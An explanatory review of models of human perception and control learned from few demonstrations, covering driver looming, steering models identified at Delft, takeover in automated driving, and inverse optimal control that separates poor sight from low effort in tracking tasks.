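# Models of human perception and control learned from few demonstrations, in driving and human-automation interaction

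## What these models describe and why few demonstrations matter

A sensorimotor model is a mathematical description of how a person turns sensory signals into control actions. For example, a model might describe how a driver sees a bend and turns the steering wheel. Psychologists build such models to study perception and movement. Engineers need them because cars that steer and brake by themselves have to share the road, and sometimes the controls, with people. Researchers base part of every model on theory and the rest on recorded behaviour. Each recording, called a demonstration, is a sequence of what a person could observe and what the person did. Researchers often have only a few demonstrations, such as some simulator runs, a handful of curves, or a few hours of traffic on one stretch of road.

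### One driver and one slower car

A driver on a motorway travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) approaches a car doing 15, so the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second. No instrument shows the driver the gap or the closing speed, but the image of the car ahead grows in the driver's eye, which researchers call looming. At 40 metres, a car 1.8 metres wide fills about 0.045 radians (2.6 degrees) of the driver's view, and at this closing speed the angle grows by about 0.011 radians per second. Dividing the growth rate by the angle gives 0.25 per second, and the inverse of that, four seconds, is the time left before the cars touch. The driver can therefore sense the urgency without knowing either distance or speed. The psychologist David Lee published a theory of braking based on time to collision in 1976. *Learning an Active Inference Model of Driver Perception and Control* (Wei, Garcia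 and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratio of growth rate to size as one of three inputs to a model of car following.

After looking, the driver estimates where the other car is and what it is doing, weighing the new glimpse against the previous estimate. The driver then decides whether to lift off the accelerator, brake hard or change lanes, and carries out the decision by foot or hand. If the driver's car slows, the image ahead grows less quickly, and the driver looks again. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, represent this loop as four connected blocks for vision, decision, motor control and the vehicle, with the vehicle's movement feeding back into vision.

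### What a model may contain

Sensory noise is the error in what the driver perceives, and its effect grows with distance. If the driver misjudges the visual angle of the car ahead by a thousandth of a radian, the estimate of the gap is wrong by about 0.9 metres at 40 metres and about 3.6 metres at 80. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, reproduce this effect with a simulated driver that sees only angles and infers distances from them. They also set a threshold below which the simulated driver doesn't perceive looming, the growth of the car's image as the gap closes. For the same closing speed, the image grows only a quarter as fast at 80 metres as at 40, so a slow approach from far off can stay below the threshold for some time. Sun and colleagues add noise directly to distance and increase its spread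 with range, up to a cap.

Delay is the time between a decision and the movement that follows. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by five metres during a half-second delay. Some models use a fixed delay. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), which applies the same ideas to pedestrians, uses a random delay. Its simulated pedestrian reconsiders only every few hundred milliseconds, because people adjust their movements in steps.

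A belief is the modelled person's probability estimate of the state of the world. A driver might believe that the car ahead is most likely 40 metres away, possibly 35, with a small chance that it has begun to brake. Each new observation shifts these probabilities, and a model can give reliable observations more weight than poor ones. The internal model is the person's own, possibly wrong, idea of how the world responds to their actions. Someone who has just changed from a light car to a loaded van may see the road well and still expect the brakes to slow the vehicle faster than they will.

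Preferences describe which outcomes a person seeks or avoids, and how strongly. Engineers write them as a reward or a cost. Schumann and colleagues model a driver who prefers to hold a chosen speed, stay in lane, avoid harsh braking and steering, keep a safety margin and, above all, not crash. These preferences conflict when a slower car appears, and their relative strength determines how early the driver slows down to keep a safe distance. Several of the models follow active inference, a theory in which perception and action both make observations match what a person expects and prefers.

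Hands and feet have limits too. Drivers work the accelerator and the brake with one foot, so Schumann and colleagues impose a 0.2-second pause when their driver changes pedals. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) has a smoother rule for the same kind of limit:

a(t) = a(t−1) + [a\* − a(t−1)] / w

a(t) is the acceleration at the current time step, a\* is the acceleration the driver intends, and w sets how sluggish the response is. With w equal to 5, the car's acceleration covers a fifth of the difference between a(t) and a\* in the first step and 36% of it after two.

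Few models contain all of this, and what to include depends on the use. *Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) describes a driver's steering with a preferred position in the lane and a distance at which the driver aims ahead. It leaves out sensory noise and belief.

### Why recordings are few

Kim and colleagues observe that lane keeping varies from driver to driver while conventional assistance follows a nominal driver, and that people may override a system that does not steer as they would. A model of one driver needs that driver's data, because recordings of a thousand others help show what range of habits is plausible but cannot show which of them this driver has.

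Experiments are also short. A volunteer may spend an hour or two in a simulator, and an event will surprise them only once or twice before they start to expect it. In studies of drivers taking back control from automation, each trial adds very little data because the relevant period after the takeover lasts only a few seconds. Sun and colleagues point out that the driver's state is changing during those seconds.

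Demonstrations are scarcest for emergencies. The largest study of everyday driving, the naturalistic part of the second Strategic Highway Research Program in the United States (SHRP 2), recorded more than 3,500 people driving about 34 million miles in their own cars. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) reports that the study captured about 2,000 crashes, many of them minor, and about 7,000 near-crashes. That is about two near-crashes per participant, too few to show how any one person behaves in an emergency. The study cost around $155 million and produced more than a million hours of driving, according to *SynSHRP2* (2025), a public data set of its dangerous events. Crashes serious enough for a police report are rarer still, at 3.29 per million miles in the United States in 2022. The few cases also differ from one another, because drivers brake and swerve in diverse ways before a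 collision, according to analyses cited in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026).

### Assumptions in place of data

Behaviour cloning assumes almost nothing about the demonstrator and trains a neural network to copy the recorded action for each recorded observation. Given many recordings of drivers approaching slower cars, for example, the network learns how hard they braked at each gap and closing speed. No part of it represents noisy sight, beliefs or goals. Such a network can have millions of adjustable numbers, so it needs a lot of data. One measure of its accuracy is endpoint error, the distance between where it predicts the car will end up and where the car does end up. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) estimates that a network trained on about 8,000 hours of driving would need some 4,000 more hours (over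 ten years of driving an hour a day) to cut this error by 1%, and about 29,000 more to cut it by 3%.

The Intelligent Driver Model, a structured model common in traffic simulators, computes acceleration from a driver's speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference in speed. Its five unknowns are the driver's desired speed, smallest tolerated gap, preferred time gap, strongest acceleration and strongest braking. A few minutes of data from following another car can narrow these down considerably. Models that represent a driver's beliefs and preferences have more unknowns, though usually far fewer than a neural network.

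To fit such a model, a researcher picks trial values for the unknowns, computes what a driver with those values would do in each recorded situation, and calculates how probable the recorded actions are under those values. The researcher then adjusts the values until that probability stops rising. When the unknowns include the person's costs, and sometimes their noise and beliefs, the method is called inverse optimal control or inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes that people act well given what they see, believe and want, so what they want can be inferred from their actions.

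These models need little data because they assume a structure, but if that structure is wrong, more data will not correct it. The five-number rule cannot represent a driver who glances at a phone, so fitting it to a thousand hours of distracted driving would only make its five numbers a poor average. Schumann and colleagues also note that most models built from explicit mechanisms cover one type of situation or one aspect of behaviour, such as reaction time behind a braking car. Networks trained on large data sets generalise better across ordinary traffic, but those data sets contain little collision avoidance to learn from.

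Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, consider a learned model good enough if it captures the aspects of behaviour that decide how an interaction turns out, even if it does not represent the underlying mechanisms. They worry that people will not be able to tell from the model which aspects those are, and so will have to identify them separately before calling it fit for use.

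Structured models have their own weakness, poor identifiability, which means that several sets of values for the unknowns can explain the data equally well. A driver who brakes early behind a slower car may dislike short gaps or may believe that their own car's brakes are weak, and the recording can look the same either way. Wei and colleagues show that this problem is general when both the driver's preferences and internal model are unknown, and they address it by assuming that drivers have a reasonably accurate idea of how traffic moves. Kim and colleagues estimate a distribution of plausible values to show the remaining uncertainty. The ambiguity matters when conditions change. In a car with stronger brakes, a driver who had distrusted the old brakes would learn to brake later, while one who dislikes short gaps would keep braking early.

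### Two ways to test a model

In an open-loop test, the model predicts a person's next action from the recorded history. For example, it receives the first ten seconds of a real approach to a slower car and predicts how hard the driver brakes next. The following prediction also starts from the real recording, regardless of what the model predicted before. In a closed-loop test, the model controls the vehicle. If it brakes slightly too gently, the gap becomes slightly too short, and the model must make its next decision from that shorter gap.

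Small errors can carry a model into situations unlike those in its training data, a problem called distribution shift. For example, a network trained only on calm motorway driving may end up five metres behind a lorry. Wei and colleagues say this is why the two tests differ so much in kind. Researchers disagree about how well success in one test predicts success in the other. Earlier comparisons between different models found little connection. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports that both scores improved with size in a series of networks of one design. Because that result covers only one design, it does not settle how a cloned network would compare with a structured model.

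### Where automation uses them

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, distinguishes two kinds of driving automation. A driver control assistance system, at level 2 of the industry's automation scale, steers and adjusts speed while the driver supervises it and remains responsible throughout. An automated driving system, at levels 3 to 5, performs the entire driving task under the conditions for which it was designed, and only this kind may let the driver do something else. It may still have to return control to the driver. The regulation on automated lane keeping, reproduced by MarkLines, a car industry information service, requires the system to hand the task back safely and to be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond properly.

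A takeover is the moment when a person resumes control, and the seconds after it. A supervising driver may have to take over without being asked because the system has missed something. UNECE warns that drivers watch a good system less closely over time, and that in-car monitoring can detect hands off the wheel or eyes off the road but cannot directly assess whether the driver is thinking about something else. Sun and colleagues want a driver model to fill part of this gap. The model would use a driver's first movements after resuming control to estimate the driver's current limitations and predict the next seconds of steering and braking, early enough for the car to help.

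A steering assistance system that shares control with a driver can aim for the path that driver would take through a curve, if it has a model of how the driver chooses paths.

Other uses concern people outside the car. An automated vehicle planning a lane change has to predict how the driver behind will react. Markkula and Dogar point out that a car will not drive defensively enough if its model assumes the driver ahead never reacts late or brakes too hard. With household robots, by contrast, they note that a bad model of people may cause only annoyance and another round of design. Simulated drivers used for testing must also reproduce both human skill and human lapses, because an automated car can drive many virtual miles among flawless drivers without meeting the situations that cause crashes.

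The first global rules for fully automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, require such systems to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Applying that standard to a particular near-crash requires working out what a competent driver would have done, and when.

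## Steering a winding road: a model read from measured responses

In the 1960s the engineer Duane McRuer and colleagues studied pilots and other operators with a very plain task. A person watched an error on a display, such as the gap between a pointer and a mark, and moved a control to bring it back to zero. Engineers call this compensatory tracking. People changed their behaviour with every machine. When the machine responded instantly they smoothed their movements, and when it was sluggish they reacted to how fast the error was growing as well as to its size. But person and machine together behaved in nearly the same way each time. The crossover model puts this regularity into a formula, which van der El, Pool and Mulder (2019), in *Measuring and modeling driver steering behavior*, take as their starting point for driving:

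person × machine = ωc · e^(−jωT) / (jω)

Here ω is how quickly the error sways back and forth, in radians per second (a full sway is about 6.3 radians), T is the total delay between seeing the error and acting on it, and ωc is the crossover frequency. The correction is ωc/ω times as large as the error, and it comes T seconds plus a quarter of a sway late. The j in the denominator represents the quarter-sway lag. People therefore correct slow errors almost completely and mostly leave fast ones alone. At ωc the correction is exactly as large as the error, and the formula is meant to hold only near that frequency.

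### What a tenth of a second costs

Suppose ωc is 4 radians per second, about one sway every 1.6 seconds, and T is 0.25 seconds. The quarter-sway lag is 90 degrees, and the delay adds 4 × 0.25 = 1 radian, or 57 degrees, for a total of 147. If the total reached 180 degrees, each correction would arrive just as the error had swung to the other side, and would push it further out. The remaining 33 degrees are called the phase margin. Another 0.1 seconds of delay reduces the margin by 23 degrees to 10, so the vehicle weaves back and forth several times after every disturbance. At a total delay of about 0.39 seconds, the margin reaches zero and the loop becomes unstable.

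This matters for any automation between the driver and the wheels. A steering system that filters the driver's commands can add lag, and so can the video link to a remote driver. People do adapt to lag. With 0.35 seconds of delay, a driver who responds more gently and lowers ωc to about 2.9 gets the 33 degrees back, but steers less precisely. For a slow disturbance that sways once every 12.6 seconds, the uncorrected part rises from 13% to 18%. The riskiest time is probably just after the lag appears, while the driver is still steering as firmly as before. *Global stability of vehicle-with-driver dynamics via Sum-of-Squares programming* (2025) examines the stability of a whole car and its driver. It combines a model of a car at constant speed with a driver who steers towards a point ahead after a delay of 0.2 seconds.

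### Separating three responses

Besides the car's current error, a driver on a winding road sees which way the road turns next, the whole scene swinging when the car changes heading, and the lines shifting when it drifts sideways. The driver responds to all of this with one output, the angle of the steering wheel, so a recording of the wheel alone cannot show which information the driver used. Recording the car's movements as well is not enough, because steering moves the car and the car's movement prompts more steering. A simple fit of one to the other can return the inverse of the car's dynamics instead of anything about the driver.

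Kasper van der El, Daan Pool, René van Paassen and Max Mulder, at Delft University of Technology, got around this by disturbing the car in precisely known ways. Their method relies on the driver's frequency response. If a road curves left and right in a pure sine wave, the steering wheel soon moves in the same rhythm, larger or smaller than the road by some ratio and earlier or later by some fraction of a cycle. Those two numbers describe the driver at that frequency, and the frequency response is the set of them across all the frequencies tested.

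The Delft road was a sum of ten sine waves and looked random. Two simulated wind gusts, one pushing the car sideways and one turning its nose, were also sums of ten waves each, and all thirty waves had different frequencies. *Identification and Modeling of Driver Multiloop Feedback and Preview Steering Control* (van der El, Pool and colleagues, 2018) lists them all. Over the 1,389 metres of road analysed, the road's waves completed 3, 9, 15 and so on up to 155 cycles, the sideways gusts 5, 11, 19 and more, and the turning gusts 7, 13, 23 and more.

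Steering at 9 cycles must therefore have started with the road. But the driver responds to the car's heading and lateral position as well as to the road ahead, and all three now vary at 9 cycles, so the measurement gives one equation with three unknown responses. The group obtained the other two equations it needed by interpolating the signals measured at neighbouring gust frequencies to 9 cycles. This step assumes that a driver's responses vary smoothly with frequency and stay the same during a run.

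Eight students and staff members drove in a simulator at a constant 50 km/h, without physical motion. The display showed only a line 10 centimetres wide, which they had to follow as accurately as possible. Each run lasted about 130 seconds, of which the researchers analysed 100. The arrangement of the road's waves changed between runs so that drivers could not memorise the bends. Drivers repeated each condition until their performance had levelled off for five runs in a row, and the researchers averaged those five.

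One condition worked as a check on the method because the view on the screen did not turn with the car, and so contained no information about heading. In that condition, the estimated response to heading was noise. When the view turned with the car, the estimated response was clear and consistent.

As van der El, Pool and Mulder describe, the method can separate only as many responses as there are independent disturbances. It also cannot tell apart two responses to the same movement. If a driver both sees the car slide sideways and feels it through the balance organs, the estimate combines the two responses.

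### One angle and five numbers

The measured responses had simple shapes. The response to lateral position looked like a weaker copy of the response to heading. The response to the road looked like the response to lateral position, moved forward in time, with the quickest bends filtered out. From these shapes van der El, Pool and colleagues (2019), in *A Unifying Theory of Driver Perception and Steering Control*, concluded that drivers pick an aim point on the road ahead and steer to close the angle between the car's heading and that point. For small angles,

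η ≈ (y_aim − y) / (U · T_la) − ψ

where η is the angle to close, y_aim and y are the sideways positions of the aim point and the car, U is the speed, T_la is the look-ahead time and ψ is the car's heading. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds puts the aim point 8.3 metres ahead. If it lies half a metre to the left, its direction is 3.4 degrees to the left. A car already pointing 2 degrees to the left has 1.4 degrees still to close. A driver with a gain of 2 answers with about 3 degrees of steering wheel, roughly a third of a second later.

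Five parameters describe a driver in this model. The averages are for the eight drivers on the winding road.

| Parameter | Meaning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead time | how far ahead the aim point lies | 0.6 s |
| Smoothing time | how much of the road beyond the aim point the driver uses to even out tight bends, which cuts corners | 0.26 s |
| Gain | degrees of steering wheel per degree of angle | 2.06 |
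| Lead time | how much the driver adds when the angle is growing | 0.19 s |
| Delay | time from seeing the angle to turning the wheel | 0.34 s |

The model began with seven parameters. One dropped out because its value was 1 for all eight drivers, and a second because two estimates of the look-ahead time agreed. The first estimate, based on how strongly a driver weighs position against heading, averaged 0.62 seconds. The second, based on how early the driver responds to a bend, averaged 0.63 seconds. The two also agreed closely for each driver. Since they come from different parts of the measurement, the group took the match as evidence that drivers respond to a single angle.

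The same paper shows that the matching setting is also nearly the best one for staying on the line. In simulation, moving the farthest point used by 0.3 seconds made the car stray ten times as far. A practised driver might therefore arrive at this setting whatever visual information they used, so the match is stronger evidence for the model as a description of steering than for a claim about vision. On straight roads, the data cannot distinguish the model from a driver who uses the vanishing point for heading and the slant of the lane line for position, because both would steer in the same way.

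On the winding road, the model accounted for an average of 94% of the variance in steering wheel angle, and more than 90% for every driver. These scores are for the average of five runs, which removes much of the random variation in steering, and for the same runs used to estimate the parameters. The researchers fitted the model only to the wheel angle, but it still reproduced all three measured responses.

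A fitted model can also simulate conditions that nobody drove. In simulations by van der El and colleagues, the car became unstable when the look-ahead time fell below about 0.3 seconds. Beyond about one second, the steering grew smoother but the car strayed further from the line. Engineers still use other models that give the driver two points, a near one for position and a far one for the coming bend. *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses a two-point model to represent the driver in a shared-steering design. The Delft group found that one point was enough to reproduce the steering, but they do not dispute earlier experiments showing that drivers need to see both regions of the road, since smoothing the bends requires a view of a whole stretch.

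### Fog and lane width

People don't normally drive by following a thin line, so *Modeling driver steering behavior in restricted-preview boundary-avoidance tasks* (van der El, Pool and colleagues, 2023) compared line following with driving in a lane 3.5 metres wide. Drivers did both in clear air and in fog that hid everything more than 7 metres ahead, which is half a second at 50 km/h. In the lane, they had only to drive as they normally would. Three of the eleven volunteers stopped because of motion sickness, and the other eight needed about three hours each. The model accounted for over 95% of the variance in steering for every driver in all four conditions.

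In clear air, drivers used the road up to about 1.2 seconds ahead. In fog, the farthest point they used was 0.44 seconds ahead with the line and 0.33 seconds with the lane, whose edges were harder to see. The fitting procedure did not include how far drivers could see, so it is reassuring that both estimates fall within the visible half second. The look-ahead time shrank less, from about 0.6 to 0.4 seconds, because drivers gave up smoothing first. They used all the road they could see to time their steering and none to cut corners. Their steering activity rose by 50 to 75%.

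Lane width had the opposite effect in clear air. The smoothing time rose from 0.43 seconds with the line to 0.64 with the lane, the gain fell, and drivers moved the wheel about 20% less. They let the car drift around the centre of the lane, with a standard deviation of 0.38 metres. In fog, they steered about 10% more with the lane than with the line.

When bends alternated faster than about once every 2.5 seconds, drivers in fog ended up further from the centre than if they had not steered at all, because their own delay made each correction too late. With a clear view, they could start turning early and cancel the delay. Fog hardly affected how they corrected for gusts, which drivers cannot see coming. Drivers could presumably also plan around lag that automation adds on a visible bend, but not when correcting for a gust.

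These roads were demanding. The standard deviation of the sideways acceleration was between 3 and 6.5 metres per second squared, while the largest values in one study of real driving were about 5. Speed was constant, though real drivers slow down for bends and fog. In *Approximating Road Geometry with Multisine Signals for Driver Identification*, Kolff, van der El and colleagues (2019) treat how differently people steer on roads built from sine waves than on real roads as an open question.

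### Steps or a continuous response

All the models so far assume that the driver responds continuously. In 1947 Arnold Tustin, who studied people aiming gun turrets, recorded long moments when the operator held the handle still between movements. Markkula, Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors*, argue that steering is also intermittent. In their account, evidence that the car needs correcting builds up in the brain, with some noise, until it reaches a threshold. The driver then makes one quick adjustment, sized to the error, and predicts how the error will shrink as a result. Only the difference between the error and this prediction counts towards the next adjustment. Without the prediction, the driver would keep turning the wheel to correct an error already dealt with, because a car takes a moment to respond.

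They tested parts of this account on recordings from a driving simulator. In ordinary lane keeping and in a task near the limits of the car's grip, a series of steps described the steering better than continuous control did. A visual measure of steering error predicted step size well, and better still after a correction for the expected effect of earlier steps. The build-up of evidence also seemed to explain better than a fixed error threshold how step size varied with the time since the last step.

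*Modelling Lane Keeping by a Hybrid Open-Closed-Loop Pulse Control Scheme* (2016) uses 200 one-minute stretches of real driving by four people on nearly straight roads at 100 to 115 km/h. It breaks their steering into short pulses that typically rose in about 0.3 seconds and fell in about 0.4. A continuous two-point model fitted to the same drives was unstable in simulation and left the road. A version that kept the continuous rule for small errors and added a pulse whenever the car was heading out of its lane stayed in lane.

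That comparison is not conclusive. The drives contained no known disturbances like the Delft gusts, which may partly explain the unstable fitted values. The two models were also treated differently. The fitted gain for the near point was causing the instability, and in the pulse model a search procedure replaced it with a value that kept the car in lane and produced smooth steering. The continuous model was not adjusted in this way.

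van der El and colleagues looked for pauses in their own data and counted any period longer than 0.3 seconds in which the wheel was almost still. Even in the easiest condition, the lane in clear air, pauses made up less than 10% of the time, and in fog they almost disappeared. Pauses became more common as the task became easier, and there was no sharp switch between two ways of steering. The group suggests that constant bends and gusts left drivers little chance to rest, and expects more pauses on gentler roads.

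A good fit therefore doesn't establish whether a driver steers continuously or in separate steps. Markkula and colleagues expect overlapping steps to look much like continuous control, and averaging over five runs hides the timing of individual steps, which varies between runs. The average response may be all an engineer needs to check whether a car and its driver remain stable together. But an assistance system also needs the timing to judge whether a driver on a quiet motorway is about to correct a drift or has stopped paying attention.

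### How much driving one estimate needs

The Delft estimates used five runs per person and condition, about eleven minutes of driving after some practice, of which eight minutes were analysed. In the 2023 experiment the model also matched single runs, although its parameters still came from the average of five runs.

A model with more parts needs more data. In *Identification and validation of a driver steering control model*, Nash and Cole (2019) represent vision, the balance organs and the arm muscles separately. They assume that drivers steer as well as these allow while trading accuracy against effort, and the fit has to infer how drivers weigh the two. The model has eleven unknowns. Five drivers each completed fourteen two-minute trials in a simulator that reproduced the car's sideways and turning motion at full scale. Nash and Cole fitted the model to 75 seconds of each trial and reserved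 the end for testing.

With one set of parameters per driver, the model accounted for 52 to 71% of the variance in the steering it was fitted to and 58 to 72% in steering not used for fitting. These scores are lower than Delft's partly because they describe single trials, which contain more of the driver's random variation. When Nash and Cole fitted each trial separately, the scores rose, but for four of the five drivers they fell again on the part not used for fitting. A little over a minute of data was too short to estimate the parameters reliably, but 17 minutes across varied conditions was enough.

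Some of the unknowns remained hard to separate. Drivers with a short estimated visual delay also had slow estimated muscles, because a long delay and slow muscles both make the hands late, and the fit can make up for less of one with more of the other. The Delft group had a related problem in the foggy lane. Their estimate of muscle speed reached the limit they had set, because their fastest disturbance was too slow to measure it. One of the clearest differences among Nash and Cole's drivers was in how heavily the model penalized steering effort. The one professional test driver was not noticeably different from the others.

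Differences between people also appear in simpler models. Kim and colleagues estimated a look-ahead distance for each of two drivers and found that one driver's was consistently shorter. Bonner and Kirchner (2026), in *Human as an Actuator Dynamic Model Identification*, fit one model to several simulator trials of a person positioning a quadcopter. They use the recorded movements over time instead of frequencies, and present the method as robust to the natural variation in a person's responses.

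None of these estimates can follow a driver whose behaviour changes during a run, which automation that adapts to its driver would need to do. Several studies at Delft address this. Plaetinck, Pool and colleagues (2025), in *Online Identification and Detection of Manual Control Adaptation with Recursive Time Series*, aim to detect a change in a person's control while it happens. Ortiz Moya, Pool and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Varying Human Operator Identification With Box-Jenkins Models*, use models that describe a person's noise as well as their response. A thesis by Smith (2025), *Time-varying identification of human effective time delay in manual control*, focuses on the delay, which determined the phase margin in the example above. *UKF-based Identification of Time-Varying Manual Control Behaviour* drops the assumption in earlier work that a person's parameters change along an S-shaped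 curve, and tests its method on compensatory tracking with a machine whose behaviour changes partway through.

Doing the same on a winding road would be harder because three responses have to be tracked at once. Detecting a change within a few seconds would also mean relying on faster waves, since the slowest wave in the Delft road took 33 seconds to complete one cycle. Those faster waves carry little information about how a driver follows long bends.

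## Tracking a moving target: separating poor sight from low effort

The gain in the Delft steering model shows how strongly a driver responds to an error, but not why one driver responds more weakly than another. Someone who sees the road badly should respond cautiously, because part of what looks like an error is noise. Someone with perfect sight may respond just as weakly because turning the wheel takes effort. A clearer view would help the first driver, while lighter steering would help the second.

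Inverse optimal control can distinguish such people by searching for the noise, costs and beliefs under which their recorded behaviour would have been the best choice. Dominik Straub, Matthias Schultheis and Constantin Rothkopf, at the Technical University of Darmstadt, developed a version for people who see and move imprecisely. Its simplest application is to a computer task that Bonnen and colleagues introduced in 2015 as a quick test of eyesight. A blurred blob wanders at random across a screen, and a person follows it with a mouse cursor.

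### An estimator and a controller

At each moment the person gets a noisy glimpse of the blob and corrects the previous estimate of its position:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (glimpse − old estimate)

K is a fraction between 0 and 1. The Kalman filter, a standard engineering method, gives the K that minimizes the estimate's average squared error. K is larger when glimpses are more reliable or the target moves more.

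The person then moves the cursor a fraction L of the way to the estimated position. Suppose the person chooses L to minimize the squared distance between cursor and target plus c times the squared movement, summed over time. Squaring penalizes one large movement more than two small ones that cover the same distance, so a person with a higher c uses a smaller L and lets the cursor lag.

When the noise follows a bell curve and does not depend on the size of the movement, K can be worked out without knowing the costs, and L without knowing the noise. For a target whose random steps have a variance of 1,

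K² / (1 − K) = 1/r and L² / (1 − L) = 1/c

where r is the variance of the noise in each glimpse.

### Two people with the same average response

Person A sees well but dislikes moving, while Person B sees poorly and moves readily. Both know exactly where their cursor is and move it exactly as intended.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of sensory noise, r | 1 | 4 |
| Cost of movement, c | 4 | 1 |
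| Estimator gain, K | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Control gain, L | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Variance that sensory noise adds to the cursor | 0.17 | 0.70 |

Suppose the target jumps sideways and stays there. After one glimpse, A's estimate moves 62% of the way to the target on average, and A's cursor moves 39% of that distance. B's estimate moves 39% of the way, and B's cursor moves 62% of that distance. Both cursors therefore cover 24% of the jump on average. Their average positions stay equal, at 48% after two steps, 66% after three and 79% after four, so averaging over more jumps won't show which of them has poor eyesight.

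We can tell A and B apart by how much their cursors vary. Sensory noise is multiplied by the same two fractions in both people before it reaches the cursor, but B's noise has four times the variance, so it adds four times as much variance to the cursor. B's cursor varies around its average path with a standard deviation of 0.83, against 0.42 for A, when a typical step of the target is 1.

The distinction matters for choosing how to help. If a sharper display cut the noise variance to a quarter for both people, B would cover 67% of a jump within two steps and A only 58%. If the effort penalty on movement were cut to a quarter instead, A would cover 67% and B 58%.

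Real hands also slip, which complicates the comparison. If each of A's movements had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.57, A's cursor would vary as much as B's overall. B's errors would still last longer, because B needs several glimpses to correct a wrong estimate, while A can see a slip of the hand and start correcting it at once. The correlation between one cursor deviation and the next would be 0.80 for B and 0.66 for A. A method that uses the whole recorded path can detect this difference, but one that uses only the average and the spread may miss it.

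### What the person saw and the researcher did not

The researcher records the target and the cursor but not the person's glimpses or estimates. The likelihood is the probability of the recorded path under trial values of noise and cost, averaged over everything the person might have seen.

Suppose a cursor starts at 0 and moves by 0.39. If the person has A's values, they estimated the target to be at 1.0, because A covers 39% of the estimated distance. If they have B's values, they estimated 0.63. The target is now at 2. Both sets of values predict an average next movement of 0.48, but the standard deviation is 0.24 for A and 0.48 for B. A movement of 0.9 is therefore about 1.6 times as probable under B's values as under A's, while a movement of 0.5 is twice as probable under A's. These ratios can be multiplied across movements, and after twenty movements by A, the product typically favours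 A's values by several hundred to one. Choosing between two known candidates is much easier than estimating half a dozen unknowns, but the example shows why a short recording can carry so much information.

When the hand slips, a movement no longer reveals the person's estimate exactly. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, therefore keep a probability distribution over that estimate. Each recorded position narrows the distribution, and the estimator formula then carries it forward to the next moment. This gives a probability for every step of the recording, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, combine the likelihood with a prior distribution for each unknown, which yields a range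 of plausible values instead of one best guess.

### Noise that grows with the command

People are less accurate when they move further or push harder. Schultheis and colleagues therefore add to each movement an error whose standard deviation is proportional to the size of the command. They do the same for perception, because larger quantities are harder to judge precisely.

This kind of noise makes caution worthwhile even for a person who doesn't mind effort. If someone has c = 0 and a hand so unsteady that the standard deviation of its error is half the intended movement, the best L is 0.8, because a larger movement would add more error than it removes. A researcher who ignored the fact that the noise grows with the movement would conclude from the same L that c is about 0.3.

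It also means that K and L can no longer be computed separately. Schultheis and colleagues use Emanuel Todorov's 2005 method, which finds the best L for a given K, then the best K for that L, and repeats until neither changes. The probabilities no longer follow exact bell curves, so they approximate them at each step with a bell curve of the same mean and variance. In simulated reaches, the approximate and true spreads of paths looked nearly identical.

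Karg, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models*, study movements that begin from a state the person knows on average, such as a reach to a fixed target. They prove that with constant noise, the average movement depends only on the costs, so the noise must be estimated from the variability. The target jump above differs because it surprises the person, so the average also depends on eyesight. If the noise grows with the command, even the average reach depends on the noise. Karg and colleagues therefore search for costs and noise levels that match both the mean and the variance. They have tested the method in simulation and intend it to support people who share a task with a machine.

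Schultheis and colleagues tested their method on simulated single-joint reaches. They generated 100 movements at a time from known costs on effort, final speed and final force, then tried to recover those costs. The typical error in the logarithm of a cost was 0.027, or a few per cent. A version that ignored the growing noise had an error of 1.766, so its costs were typically wrong by a factor of six or more. Giving that version the correct average noise level reduced the error only to 0.702.

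In these tests, the researchers supplied the noise levels and the mechanics of the arm, which they argue experimenters usually know fairly well, and estimated only the costs. The estimates were worse when the recording contained only positions, as most recordings do. The error for the final-speed cost rose from 0.021 to 0.11, and for the final-force cost from 0.031 to 0.26. The movements simulated from those costs hardly changed, so somewhat different costs can evidently produce nearly the same path.

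The only real movement data in that paper came from a rhesus monkey reaching for targets. Simulations with the fitted costs looked much like the monkey's reaches, but nobody knows the monkey's true costs, so the comparison can't show that the estimates were right.

### Simulated people with unknown eyesight

The later papers estimate noise and costs at the same time. Straub and Rothkopf built four models of the tracking task, each a special case of the next:

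- An ideal observer has only one unknown, the sensory noise. The estimate itself stands in for the cursor.
- An optimal actor also has an unsteady hand and an imprecise view of the cursor.
- A bounded actor also pays for effort.
- A subjective actor may also have a wrong idea of how the target moves, for example that it has a velocity and tends to keep going.

They drew 200 sets of parameter values for the subjective actor and simulated 10, 25 or 50 trials with each, or 2, 5 or 10 minutes of tracking. With two minutes, the 95% range for sensory noise ran on average from 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value. An earlier simulation study of a conventional test, in which people make one yes-or-no judgement per trial, found a range of 0.6 to 1.6 after 800 trials, or about 20 minutes.

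They also fitted all four models to data from simulated people who had unsteady hands and disliked effort. The two models without an effort cost overestimated the sensory noise, because only that noise could account for a lagging or shaky cursor. The ideal observer, which also leaves out unsteady hands, overestimated it most. A driver model with noisy sight but no effort cost would presumably overestimate the noise too, so a driver making little effort would appear to have poor eyesight.

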